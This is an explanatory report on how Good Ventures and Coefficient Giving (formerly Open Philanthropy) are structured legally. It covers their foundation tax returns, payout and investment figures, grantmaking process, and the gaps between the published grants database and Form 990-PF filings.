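# Good Ventures: legal structure, tax filings and grant transparency

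## The legal entities and who controls them

Good Ventures is the philanthropy of Cari Tuna, a former journalist, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. The couple set out in 2010 to give away most of their wealth. Global health has received the largest share, but they are also major funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Their giving is directed by the research organisation Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) that the organisation had sent more than $580 million to AI safety by that month.

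The partnership grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. In 2011 GiveWell opened GiveWell Labs, a research arm that could consider any kind of giving, and partnered with Tuna and Moskovitz. The partners renamed the venture the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it became independent of GiveWell on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that the two groups had come to do different work. GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence to donors of every size, whereas Open Philanthropy advised a few very large donors on more debatable bets. GiveWell's board approved the separation unanimously, with conflicted directors taking no part. Accounts of the origin still differ slightly. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion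 philanthropy boom*, credits Moskovitz and Tuna with launching the organisation, while GiveWell (2017) describes its partnership with Good Ventures.

### What the law asks of each kind of entity

A charity exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code can receive tax-deductible gifts. It is a public charity if it has broad enough support or meets certain other tests. Otherwise it is a private foundation and must follow stricter rules. Charities funded by one family are usually private foundations.

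A private foundation must make qualifying distributions (grants and charitable expenses) of roughly 5% of the average market value of its investments each year, and it has until the end of the following year to do so. A foundation whose investments averaged $1 billion in 2024 would have to pay out about $50 million by the end of 2025, with a 30% tax on any shortfall. Private foundations also owe a 1.39% tax on net investment income.

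The ban on self-dealing covers nearly every sale, loan or lease between a foundation and its insiders, even at a fair price. Insiders include large donors, managers, their close relatives and companies in which these people hold more than 35%. The main exception lets a foundation pay insiders reasonable sums for professional services that its charitable work requires. The ban matters for Good Ventures because its donors also help govern the firm that advises it. The firm may advise the foundation for free. If the foundation paid for the advice, and the couple owned more than 35% of the firm, the payment would need to qualify for the exception.

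A private foundation must also largely avoid lobbying. It owes a 20% tax on money it spends on lobbying or earmarks for it, although it can give general support to a public charity that lobbies within that charity's own limits. If the foundation makes a grant to a company or a social welfare group, it must exercise expenditure responsibility, which means vetting the recipient, restricting the money to charitable purposes and collecting reports on its use. Anyone can read the foundation's annual return, Form 990-PF, which lists its grants, assets and large donors.

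A 501(c)(4) organisation, or social welfare group, may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purposes and take some part in elections, so long as electioneering is not its main activity. Donors get no tax deduction for their gifts. The public can see the group's officers and finances on its tax return, the ordinary Form 990, but not the names of its donors.

With a donor-advised fund, the donor gives money to a public charity, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The charity owns the money and can refuse a recommendation. No federal payout minimum applies to the account, and the charity's tax return reports the grants from all its accounts together. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation hosts the fund that Open Philanthropy has used. It already had more than 1,600 funds in January 2013, according to Good Ventures' *Silicon Valley Community Foundation* (2013),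 so an outsider has little chance of using the return to trace a grant to a particular donor.

None of the private foundation rules apply to a limited liability company (LLC). Its owners can use it to invest, give, lobby or support candidates under the same laws as any other business, and it does not have to publish an annual return. Running an LLC alongside a foundation is common among the very rich. Morgan Lewis' *Sharing, Services, Self-Dealing, and Co-Investing the Family Office/LLC Context* (2023), a set of slides for lawyers, uses Emerson Collective and Builders Vision as case studies and highlights two areas of foundation law: self-dealing, and the limits on how much of a business a foundation and its insiders may together own.

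### Why Open Philanthropy chose to be an LLC

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had recommended an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, and support for Greater Greater Washington's housing advocacy. Karnofsky gave the latter as an example of a contribution to a 501(c)(4). He wrote that a private foundation could have offered donors a deduction on its operating costs, but that its staff would have had less freedom to spend time on cases like these. He also wrote that the organisation might later recommend political contributions, such as those to candidates for district attorney who favoured criminal justice reform.

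The tax cost was limited because it applied only to the LLC's operating expenses. The LLC would employ staff but make no grants directly. Karnofsky expected the vast majority of the money it recommended to go through Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund to 501(c)(3) recipients, and that money would stay deductible.

The change also left outsiders with less information, because the LLC would no longer file nonprofit returns, though the nonprofits paying the grants would still file theirs. Karnofsky promised that the organisation would otherwise behave much like a nonprofit, with a board of managers, blog posts about major decisions and published write-ups of many grants. Any profits in the first three years would go to GiveWell's top charities. The law did not require the organisation to publish the posts and write-ups, so it could change its policy and publish less later.

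Karnofsky's comparison was with a private foundation, and the group could soon partly avoid the choice he described. In 2018 a separate 501(c)(3), now called Coefficient Giving Research, received $30.8 million in contributions, according to the page *Open Philanthropy* in ProPublica's database of nonprofit returns. Donors can deduct gifts that pay for research salaries there, while the LLC keeps the staff whose work needs more freedom.

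### The Good Ventures entities

Good Ventures's *Our structure and leadership* describes two corporations, both created in 2012. Good Ventures Foundation is the private foundation, and it held $7.9 billion in assets by June 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. It does not pay its directors. When Open Philanthropy's *Governance* last described the foundation, shortly before Open Philanthropy was renamed, it had no employees and relied largely on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations.

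Good Ventures LLC is a for-profit impact investment firm, which means it invests for social benefit as well as profit. Good Ventures says the LLC donates its net earnings to the foundation. The LLC publishes no tax return that outsiders could use to check this, but a large gift should appear in the foundation's list of donors. Good Ventures' more recent *Governance*, in a copy from August 2026, no longer names the LLC and refers only to "other entities that make grants and investments", which leaves open whether the LLC still operates.

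The gap matters more as the couple's investments grow. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz was among the earliest investors in the AI company Anthropic and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. According to the report, the stake was expected to be worth billions when the company went public in November 2026. If an LLC held such a stake, it would not file a nonprofit return of its own disclosing it.

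In 2011 the couple also created an older body, called simply Good Ventures, as a supporting organisation of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A supporting organisation is a public charity that exists to support another charity, and its donors may not control it. The older charity is easy to confuse with the foundation, but its returns are under taxpayer number 45-2757586, while the foundation files under 46-1008520. Impala's *Good Ventures C/O Silicon Valley Community Foundation* links the first number to the older charity. The officers listed in ProPublica's *Good Ventures* are consistent with this. They include Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital, as well as executives of the community foundation such as Emmett Carson, then its head.

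The charity began 2018 with $99.4 million in net assets and had none by the end of October. Impala puts the charity's grants that year at $99.3 million and lists the community foundation among the recipients. Good Ventures says the charity closed at the end of 2018, which is consistent with a final return covering the months through October.

### The Coefficient Giving entities

Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name on 18 November 2025, along with a push to advise more donors. It turned its programme areas into funds that other philanthropists can support. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through it in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 before the announcement. It says it had stayed separate from Good Ventures because it wanted to serve many donors.

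Most staff work at two entities that make no grants, according to an April 2026 copy of Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Coefficient Giving LLC employs the people who investigate and recommend grants or investments, and those who distribute the money. Coefficient Giving Research typically employs the people who study possible causes and evaluate results. The division is not strict, since two of the five best-paid employees on the research body's 2024 return were senior program officers, a title that usually belongs to grantmakers. Before the renaming, Open Philanthropy also placed staff who advance scientific research in that body, which may explain the overlap.

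Coefficient Giving Advisors is the newest of the entities that Coefficient Giving names. The IRS recognised it as a 501(c)(3) in 2024, and Granted AI's *Open Philanthropy Advisors Inc* lists its assets as $91.8 million and its revenue as $100.9 million. Coefficient Giving describes it as a public charity that awards recommended grants. Coefficient Giving also began substantial work with outside donors in 2024, so it probably set up the entity at least partly to take their money.

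The Coefficient Giving Action Fund, the group's 501(c)(4), is older than the LLC. Its first return covers 2016, when it received $55.2 million. Its 2024 revenue was $83.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. The group may now have a second 501(c)(4). AI Analytics' *Open Philanthropy Policy Fund* reproduces an IRS register entry for a 501(c)(4) of that name, with a January 2026 ruling date and the Action Fund's street address in Palo Alto. Coefficient Giving does not list it, and the name and address are the only evidence of a link.

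Just before the renaming, Open Philanthropy typically recommended its grants to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and said it made grants through Good Ventures "in some cases". Tuna and Moskovitz supplied most of the fund's money. The Good Ventures foundation's tax returns therefore cover only part of the couple's giving, even in the years when the foundation was growing fastest.

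| Entity | Legal form | What it does | Board at latest listing | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | Private foundation | Holds assets, pays grants | Tuna (chair), Moskovitz, Makan (August 2026) | Form 990-PF |
| Good Ventures LLC | For-profit LLC | Invests, gives net earnings to the foundation | No managers named | None |
| Good Ventures (2011–2018) | Public charity | Paid grants | Tuna, Moskovitz, Makan and community foundation executives (2018) | Form 990 |
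| Coefficient Giving LLC | LLC | Employs grantmaking and operations staff | Tuna (chair), Moskovitz, Hassenfeld, Berger (April 2026) | None |
| Coefficient Giving Research | 501(c)(3), files as a public charity | Employs researchers | Tuna (chair), Moskovitz, Mehta, Berger (April 2026) | Form 990 |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors | Public charity | Pays recommended grants | Tuna among the directors (2024) | Form 990 |
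| Coefficient Giving Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | Pays grants, including for policy advocacy | Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger, Makan, Karnofsky (2024) | Form 990 |
| Fund at Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Donor-advised fund | Pays recommended grants | None of its own | Inside the host charity's Form 990 |

The two groups often make joint statements. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced the sum on 30 November as a commitment that Coefficient Giving was making "in partnership with Good Ventures". Neither the LLC nor the research body makes grants, so the money will have to come from one or more of the other entities.

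### Who sits on the boards

Tuna sits on each of the group's boards whose members are public, and Moskovitz sits on each one with a full published list of members. Together they hold two of the three seats at Good Ventures Foundation, so they can outvote the third director. They hold two of the four seats at both the LLC and Coefficient Giving Research.

That is a larger share than they had before the renaming, when each of those boards had five members. Karnofsky has since left both. Makan has left the research body's board but was still a director of the foundation in August 2026. Rakesh Mehta now sits on the research body's board, and Tuna has replaced Moskovitz as its chair. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, sits on both boards.

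Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, is the only manager of the LLC who is neither its chief executive nor one of the couple. Tuna sits on GiveWell's board. GiveWell discloses both seats and describes the two organisations as separate, with their own finances and governing bodies. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell's operations at 20% of its operating expenses. The cap does not apply to the far larger sums they give to the charities GiveWell recommends.

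An LLC's owners usually choose its managers, under an agreement they can keep private, so knowing who holds the seats shows only part of who controls it. Coefficient Giving's account of its structure names the managers but not the owners. The sister nonprofits' tax returns show very little about the people who run the LLC. Berger drew no pay from either the Action Fund or the research body in 2024, so his salary presumably comes from the LLC, which need not publish it. Civic Intelligence's *Cari Tuna*, a compilation of returns, lists Tuna as working what appear to be one or two hours a week at the foundation, the Action Fund and Advisors, and half an hour at the research body, all unpaid. Those figures would not include any hours she spends on the LLC.

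Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can recommend recusal, an independent reviewer, or disclosure to other approvers. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list, and the policy discourages them from joining grantees' boards. The public summary of the policy applies to "team members" and gives no separate rules for the directors and managers.

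## What the foundation's tax returns show

Good Ventures Foundation had total assets of $27.0 million in June 2013, at the end of its first reported year. It had $1.48 billion by June 2018, $5.86 billion by June 2023 and $7.94 billion by June 2024, according to totals ProPublica takes from its annual returns. The returns, filed on Form 990-PF, also show who gave the money, how the foundation invested it and which firms it paid.

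Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile for charities seeking funders, has a newer figure of $10.1 billion. The figure is unlabelled but is almost certainly total assets, since nothing else in the foundation's accounts has been close to that size. Kindora dates its data to fiscal year 2026, but the figure more likely comes from the return for the year to June 2025, because the grants listed for 2026 include two for the winter 2024–25 cohort of an AI safety training programme.

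| Year to June | Total assets ($ million) | Gifts received ($ million) | Disbursed for charity ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 0 |
| 2014 | 261.2 | 224.9 | 2.4 |
| 2015 | 491.5 | 226.1 | 7.6 |
| 2016 | 738.5 | 252.8 | 18.0 |
| 2017 | 1,015.5 | 279.2 | 76.6 |
| 2018 | 1,480.0 | 403.3 | 39.3 |
| 2019 | 2,114.5 | 552.2 | 106.3 |
| 2020 | 3,336.3 | 1,017.2 | 151.3 |
| 2021 | 4,383.6 | 269.7 | 168.4 |
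| 2022 | 4,000.6 | 170.5 | 343.6 |
| 2023 | 5,864.0 | 1,911.4 | 337.7 |
| 2024 | 7,935.5 | 801.2 | 377.4 |

Over these twelve years the foundation received $6.14 billion in gifts and paid out $1.63 billion. Its investments earned roughly $3.6 billion before expenses. The foundation therefore still holds most of the money it has taken in, and investment returns account for a large part of its growth.

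Market losses have also reduced the foundation's net assets. In the year to June 2022, its income exceeded its expenses by $221 million, yet its net assets fell by $433 million, which implies paper losses of about $650 million on its investments.

### Income and tax in the year to June 2023

The largest gift so far appears in Good Ventures Foundation's tax return for the year to June 2023, when Moskovitz gave $1.911 billion. Nearly all of it was in publicly traded securities, which the foundation received on 15 June, two weeks before the year closed. The return does not list the companies. The only other donor was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies, which gave $161,864.

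Total revenue was $2.21 billion. Apart from the gifts, the main items were $231 million from alternative investments (which include private equity and hedge funds) and $55 million in dividends and interest.

The return lists the foundation's gain on assets it sold as $7.4 million in its books and $1.81 billion for tax. The figures differ because the books value a donated share at its market price on the day the foundation receives it, while the tax calculation uses the donor's original cost. If a company founder paid $1 for a share and donated it when it was worth $100, and the foundation then sold it for $101, the gain would be $1 in the books and $100 for tax.

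These figures also suggest that the foundation sold much of Moskovitz's gift within days. It sold publicly traded securities for $2.01 billion that had originally cost $235 million, for a taxable gain of $1.78 billion. At the start of the year it had owned $881 million of corporate stock. Even if it had sold all of that stock, and the stock had cost nothing, about half of the gain would have had to come from somewhere else, and the June gift is the only plausible source.

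Good Ventures Foundation calculated its tax by adding its capital gains to $62 million in dividends and interest and $8 million in other investment income, then subtracting $28 million in investment expenses. That left $1.853 billion, on which the 1.39% tax was $25.8 million. If the calculation had used the book gain instead of the taxable gain, the tax would have been about $0.7 million.

### How much it had to give away

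The foundation's minimum payout for the year to June 2023 worked out as follows:

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Average value of securities | 1,869.9 |
| Average cash | 402.4 |
| Other assets | 2,204.8 |
| Total | 4,477.1 |
| Less 1.5% allowance for cash needed in charitable work | −67.2 |
| Value subject to the rule | 4,410.0 |
| 5% of that value | 220.5 |
| Less taxes | −25.9 |
| Plus grant money that recipients returned | +2.2 |
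| **Required payout** | **196.8** |
| **Actual qualifying distributions** | **337.7** |

The value subject to the rule was well below the year-end total of $5.86 billion, mainly because the rule uses average values for securities and cash. A gift that arrived in mid-June could have little effect on a twelve-month average. The foundation would have met the rule even if it had applied to the year-end total, because 5% of that total is $293 million, less than the foundation distributed.

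The distributions consisted of $320.9 million in grants and $16.7 million in administrative costs. They exceeded the required minimum by $140.9 million, and the foundation already had a surplus of $129.6 million from the previous year. It can count such surpluses toward later minimums for up to five years. By June 2023 its accumulated surplus was $270.5 million, more than that year's requirement, so the rule did not require it to give more.

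The foundation may have to disburse more as it grows. Its average assets in the year to June 2024 were probably around $6.9 billion, which would put the minimum payout at about $340 million before taxes, and it disbursed $377.4 million. If its average assets were $10.1 billion, the minimum would be close to $500 million a year, more than it had disbursed in any year up to June 2024. It could use the surplus to cover a shortfall, but not for long.

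Reported totals for the foundation's giving vary because its tax return includes several figures that can be mistaken for the total. In the year to June 2023, the foundation paid $320.9 million in grants but recorded $369.4 million as a grant expense, because it records some grants when it promises them. Granted AI, a site for grant seekers, lists the $369.4 million as grants paid and describes total expenses of $423.4 million as grantmaking, though that figure includes $33.3 million in taxes. For the following year, Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, another profile for grant seekers, lists 493 grants worth $357.5 million, up from 464 the year before.

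### Who does the work

Tuna, Moskovitz, Makan and the assistant secretary, Tom Van Loben Sels, each worked unpaid for the foundation for an average of one hour a week in the year to June 2023. Grantable shows the same hours on the next return.

Good Ventures Foundation had no employees of its own and spent most of its administrative money on one contractor. It paid Philanthropic Services Corp $14.4 million for "grant administration", about 4.5% of the amount it paid in grants. The return does not break down the fee, which could cover anything from processing payments to investigating grants.

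The company's other known customers belong to the Open Philanthropy group. Siviq's *Philanthropic Services Corp*, a compilation from tax returns, shows that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund paid the company $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. The group's research charity paid it another $1.2 million. These customers make the company look more like a back office for the couple's philanthropy than a firm that competes for outside business. Neither Siviq nor the foundation's return lists the company's owners.

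The company shares the foundation's address, 314 Lytton Avenue in Palo Alto, but this is weak evidence of common ownership. The return lists the same address for Moskovitz, for Apercen Partners, which keeps the foundation's books, and for the many people who received scholarships and prizes, so it may be little more than a mailing address.

In response to a question about self-dealing, the foundation answered "No" when asked whether it had paid compensation to a "disqualified person", the tax code's term for an insider. If the answer was correct, Tuna, Moskovitz and the other insiders together held no more than 35% of Philanthropic Services Corp that year, since a larger stake would have made the company an insider too. They could still have held a smaller stake, and an ownership test does not show who directs the company's work.

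Two of the other large contractors were investment managers. Value Aligned Research Advisors, of Princeton, New Jersey, received $1.56 million, and SLC Management received $584,000. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, earned $690,000 for project consulting, and the law firm Arnold & Porter earned $428,000. The foundation paid five more contractors over $50,000 each, but the form does not require it to name them.

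Good Ventures Foundation also reported that it was under "common control" with the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the group's 501(c)(4). It stated that it had not transferred cash or other assets to, or shared facilities or paid employees with, any such organisation. The Action Fund's money that year must therefore have come from elsewhere.

### Where it invests

At the end of June 2023, the foundation held about two fifths of its assets in corporate stock and nearly as much in funds and other investments.

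| Type of asset | Value ($ million) | Share of total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate stock | 2,414.5 | 41% |
| Funds and other investments | 2,340.1 | 40% |
| Government bonds | 430.2 | 7% |
| Cash and short-term savings | 382.2 | 7% |
| Corporate bonds | 295.1 | 5% |

The return lists the stock company by company. The foundation owned shares in several hundred businesses, many of them in amounts of one or two million dollars, but five technology holdings were far larger:

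| Company | Part in the AI industry | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sells AI products and computing power | 280.6 |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | 278.3 |
| TSMC | Manufactures chips | 226.4 |
| Alphabet (class A) | Owns Google and develops AI models | 189.4 |
| ASML | Builds machines for making chips | 135.3 |

Together they came to $1.11 billion, or 46% of the corporate stock and 19% of all assets. Another $307 million was in ten companies that make chips, chipmaking equipment, chip design software or data-centre networks: Lam Research, Intel, Applied Materials, Cadence, Micron, AMD, Arista, Synopsys, KLA and Marvell. Including these brings the share of corporate stock to 59%.

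An ordinary index fund would not have held this mix. Apple was the world's most valuable listed company at the time, yet the foundation held only $6.8 million in Apple shares, about one fortieth of the value of its Nvidia holding.

Good Ventures Foundation gave no reason for the concentration, and the form does not require one. The return also does not show whether the foundation's managers bought these shares or Moskovitz donated them. It lists Value Aligned Research Advisors only as a paid investment manager and does not specify which assets the firm managed.

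The same list includes direct stakes in private companies. The largest was $88.9 million in Impossible Foods, the investment that Open Philanthropy had recommended by 2017. The foundation also held $27.1 million of Sherlock Biosciences, which develops diagnostic tests, and $27.0 million of Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company. The foundation's shares in Asana, Moskovitz's listed company, were worth $37.9 million. The list includes neither Meta, the parent of Facebook, nor Anthropic. Any interest the foundation had in Anthropic at that date must have been indirect, for example through a fund.

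The foundation's investments did very well in the year to June 2024, according to ProPublica's figures. Dividends, profits on sales and other income came to $704 million. Net assets also rose by about $984 million that the income figures do not explain. On the previous tax return, the equivalent item consisted entirely of unrealised gains. The combined investment return was about $1.7 billion, or 30% of net assets at the start of the year. ProPublica's figures are totals without individual holdings, so they cannot show whether the foundation kept its AI shares. A portfolio heavy in AI companies could have produced this return, but so could other investments.

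### What the form leaves out

The return lists the foundation's individual shareholdings, such as $660,394 of shares in 3M, but gives only a total for each category of fund, including $847 million in private equity, $438 million in private credit, $353 million in hedge funds and $173 million in venture capital. It doesn't name the funds or the companies they own, so the foundation's full exposure to AI could be larger than the list of shares suggests.

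Some of the foundation's investments overlap with those of its directors. The form requires a foundation to name any manager who owns at least 10% of a business or partnership in which the foundation also owns at least 10%. Good Ventures Foundation named Tuna, Moskovitz and Makan. It did not have to identify the businesses or partnerships, or say whether all three directors had stakes in the same ones. The foundation also reported no holdings above the legal limit on what a foundation and its insiders may own together.

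The returns also omit spending by Good Ventures LLC and the LLC that employs Open Philanthropy's staff. The foundation must report its own payments to contractors, but not what those contractors or any affiliated LLC spend. The section on common control covers only certain tax-exempt organisations, so it includes the Action Fund but not the LLCs.

For each grant, the return lists the recipient and the amount, and describes the purpose in a few words. For some of the largest grants, including several of $10 million or more, the only stated purpose is "general support". An outsider can use the return to confirm that the foundation paid the money, but not to learn why it chose a recipient or what results it expected.

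The information is also old by the time it appears. The foundation used an extension for the year to June 2023, and an officer signed the return on 15 May 2024, so a grant paid in July 2022 could go unreported for 22 months. The OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* partly supplement the returns because they follow calendar years. They show that $128.6 million of the foundation's development finance went to civil society organisations in 2024. But development finance is aid to poorer countries, so the figures are of little use for tracking the foundation's AI safety grants.

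If the foundation keeps to the same timetable, grants it has paid since July 2025 will start to appear in about May 2027. Any Anthropic shares it received around the company's stock market listing in November 2026 would not appear until about May 2028.

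## How a grant is paid and published

Staff at Coefficient Giving investigate the recipient, another legal entity pays the money, and an entry usually appears in a database on Coefficient Giving's website. The tax return follows months or years later and is usually the last public record of the grant. The database and the return often give different amounts for the same grant, and sometimes different recipients.

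### From first conversation to payment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. First, a staff member called the grant investigator talks to a possible recipient and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If the colleagues are interested, the investigator usually spends one to three months studying the proposal, which takes about 20 hours of the recipient's time. Complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. The investigator then sends a fuller write-up to a manager and senior leadership, who usually decide within two weeks whether to approve the grant "conditionally".

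In the fourth stage, Coefficient Giving LLC recommends the grant to the entity that will pay it. The payer may be Good Ventures Foundation, Coefficient Giving Advisors, or a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust, another public charity that hosts such funds. The payer carries out legal checks and makes the final decision. In the fifth stage, after payment, the investigator typically checks in about every six months and considers whether to renew the grant.

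Payers almost never refuse to fund a conditionally approved grant. More than 99.5% of these grants have received funding, and in most of the other cases the recipient asked to cancel or postpone. Coefficient Giving therefore makes the decision on a grant's merits. Some of its senior staff can also recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval.

Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* defined a "recommended" grant as one that an investigator had proposed and that he and Tuna, one of the donors, had approved. The current description mentions only senior staff and leadership, so it is unclear whether Tuna still approves individual grants.

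### How the route depends on the recipient

| Recipient | Main legal step | Formal reports | Median days to payment, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public charity | Confirm its status in the tax authority's database | Not by default | 22 (universities: 50) |
| Foreign nonprofit | Equivalency determination or expenditure responsibility | Sometimes | 40 (universities: 76) |
| Company | Expenditure responsibility | Yes | Not published |
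| Individual | For a foundation's study grants, a selection procedure the tax authority has approved | Usually | 22 |
| 501(c)(4) organisation or lobbying project | Find a payer that may fund lobbying, and check what it must disclose | Usually | Not published |

The waiting times are a rough guide, because Coefficient Giving describes them both as running from conditional approval and as running from formal approval.

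An equivalency determination is a finding that a foreign group is the equivalent of a US public charity, which lets the payer treat it like one. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that some groups already have a certificate, which Coefficient Giving can buy. Otherwise, either procedure commonly takes 45 to 90 days. The result appears in the foundation's tax return, which lists AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, as a public charity, and L214, a French animal welfare group, as a non-charity subject to expenditure responsibility.

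For a 501(c)(4) organisation, the obvious payer is the Coefficient Giving Action Fund.

A donor-advised fund can make grants to charities and, with expenditure responsibility, to companies, but the law effectively bars grants to individuals. The host charity collects any required reports. Coefficient Giving tells recipients that it typically does not see the reports sent to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, does not use them in renewal decisions, and prefers that they spend "minimal time" on them. Its own check-ins, which are private, matter more.

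The choice of payer can also affect whether a recipient qualifies as a public charity. Coefficient Giving says that grants from its donor-advised funds count as public support, while grants from Good Ventures Foundation or the Action Fund do not. A new charity with few other donors therefore has good reason to prefer a grant from a donor-advised fund, even though those grants are the hardest for outsiders to trace.

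### What the monitoring records show

In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation listed 35 grants under expenditure responsibility. One went to Metaculus Inc, a company that runs a website for forecasting events. The foundation awarded Metaculus $5.5 million on 27 May 2022 to develop a new framework for the site, and paid half that day and half on 5 January 2023.

The return lists one report from Metaculus, dated 31 March 2023, and shows that Metaculus had spent $1.6 million, or 29% of the award. The foundation also stated that Metaculus had not diverted any of the money. The foundation made the second payment almost three months before the report, so it did not wait for a formal account of the first half before paying the rest, though staff may have checked in by phone.

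Metaculus received another $1.5 million in May 2023 to improve its forecasting and modelling tools, and the foundation still owed it $1.5 million for the same purpose. The return lists no report on that grant, and its columns for the date and results of any verification are blank for all 35 grants. A foundation doesn't have to verify a report independently unless it has reason to doubt it. These records can show where the money went, but not what Metaculus built or how well it worked.

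The foundation had received no reports on 12 of the 35 grants. Several of these grants were recent, but four dated from July 2022, about 22 months before an officer signed the return. The largest were $2.4 million to Sinergia Animal and $1.6 million to Compassion in World Farming International, both for farm animal welfare. The list includes reports from other recipients as late as May 2024, so a cutoff at the end of the financial year does not explain the gaps. Both groups had reported on earlier grants, and a clerical error is as plausible as a missing report.

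### What the grants database contains

According to Open Philanthropy, the old database covered both grants and impact investments. Its columns showed each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but not the entity that paid it.

Coefficient Giving has since split the database by fund. Its policy, *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, says that each fund's database includes "the vast majority" of its grants and that entries typically appear within a few months. Some appear later because the recipient wants to announce the grant first. An entry may combine several similar grants, and some entries cover contracts, such as payments for research that anyone can use. The policy does not mention a downloadable file or promise to name the payer. Outsiders have made their own copies. For example, Longterm Wiki's page *AI Safety Support* links to 2,625 other grants by Coefficient Giving.

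Coefficient Giving leaves out grants when publication could endanger recipients, invade their privacy or make their work much less effective. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gave the examples of people in countries whose governments have targeted charity workers and groups working on contentious political issues, whose opponents could use the information to prepare. In 2016 Open Philanthropy also left out some grants that its staff had advised Good Ventures on but that were outside its usual focus areas.

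These policies do not give the number or value of the missing grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an outside guide to funders, bases its figures on the public entries of two Coefficient Giving funds, and its compiler does not know the total for unpublished grants. Given the stated reasons for not publishing some grants, political work is more likely to be missing than, say, malaria research, so the database probably understates political giving.

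Individuals have more privacy in the database than on the tax return. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients on new grant pages and removed names from some old ones. The foundation's return for the year to June 2023 lists well over 100 people who received scholarships or prizes, and how much each received.

### From long write-ups to short entries

Open Philanthropy originally published an in-depth account of most grants. Its *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant* says the aim was to set out both its hopes for a grant and its reservations. Open Philanthropy made exceptions to save staff time or when a recipient was uncomfortable with the proposed text.

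That practice ended in September 2016. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) argued that full explanations had come to take more work and be less useful. Two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken him more than 70 hours, yet they gave only a broad outline of the case. General readers rarely offered helpful criticism, so the staff relied on specialists for it. Public write-ups had once doubled as the internal case for a grant, but the staff had begun to write separate internal documents, which made the public ones extra work.

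He also worried about controversy. Detailed accounts could help opponents anticipate a recipient's plans, expose staff to harassment or damage the organisation's reputation. On AI, he worried that some people would see the organisation as alarmist and others would see it as obsessed with technology. He began to avoid the word "transparency", which he thought implied that the organisation would explain everything.

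These are good reasons to write shorter explanations, and the concern about opponents can also justify not publishing a grant at all. But they don't justify omitting the payer from a published entry, since naming the payer would take little time and would rarely reveal a recipient's strategy.

Many entries kept a short summary after 2016. One, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, covered a $100,000 grant to AI Impacts, a research group. It named the grant investigator, identified the grant as discretionary, and said the money would go through another organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Open Philanthropy stopped producing such summaries for most grants in mid-2025, but the guidance for recipients still says that the website will by default outline a grant's purpose and the reasons for funding it.

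### Matching the database to the tax return

One page of the old database, from Open Philanthropy, lists 25 grants that can be checked against the foundation's return for the year to June 2023. Eleven match to the dollar. Another seven appear on the return with a different amount, and seven have no clear counterpart. These examples show the main causes:

| Database entry | Amount in database | On the return | Likely explanation |
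|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI, workshop | $50,532 | $50,532 to the Centre for Effective Altruism | Another charity received the money for the project |
| American University, solar geoengineering | $200,000 | $100,000 | Payments fell in different years |
| Malaria No More UK | $2,926,561 | $1,508,713 paid, $1,590,330 owed | Exchange rates changed |
| University of Washington, pollution model | $442,862 | $422,862 | Typing error in one record |
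| Clinton Health Access Initiative | $10,443,685 | None | Another payer or another year |
| University Organizer Fellowship | $6,798,374 | No single line | One entry covers many grants |

Several of these problems affect a grant for research on whether AI models have "situational awareness", meaning knowledge of what they are and of their circumstances. The database entry describes three grants totalling $408,971 to AI Safety Support, Effective Ventures Foundation USA and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The return shows only one payment for this purpose, $197,960 to AI Safety Support, which is less than half of that total. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in September 2025, and Longterm Wiki now lists it as about $444,000, although the text still gives the earlier total.

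#### RAND

In the year to June 2023, the foundation paid RAND, a policy research organisation, $26.7 million in four payments: $10.5 million, $10 million, $5.5 million and $666,667. It still owed RAND $23.8 million, made up of $10 million, $7.5 million, $1,333,333 and two sums of $2.5 million.

Together they total exactly $50.5 million, which suggests that they are parts of several round awards. For instance, the $666,667 payment and the $1,333,333 debt add up to $2 million and probably belong to one award payable in thirds. The other amounts could be grouped into awards in more than one way.

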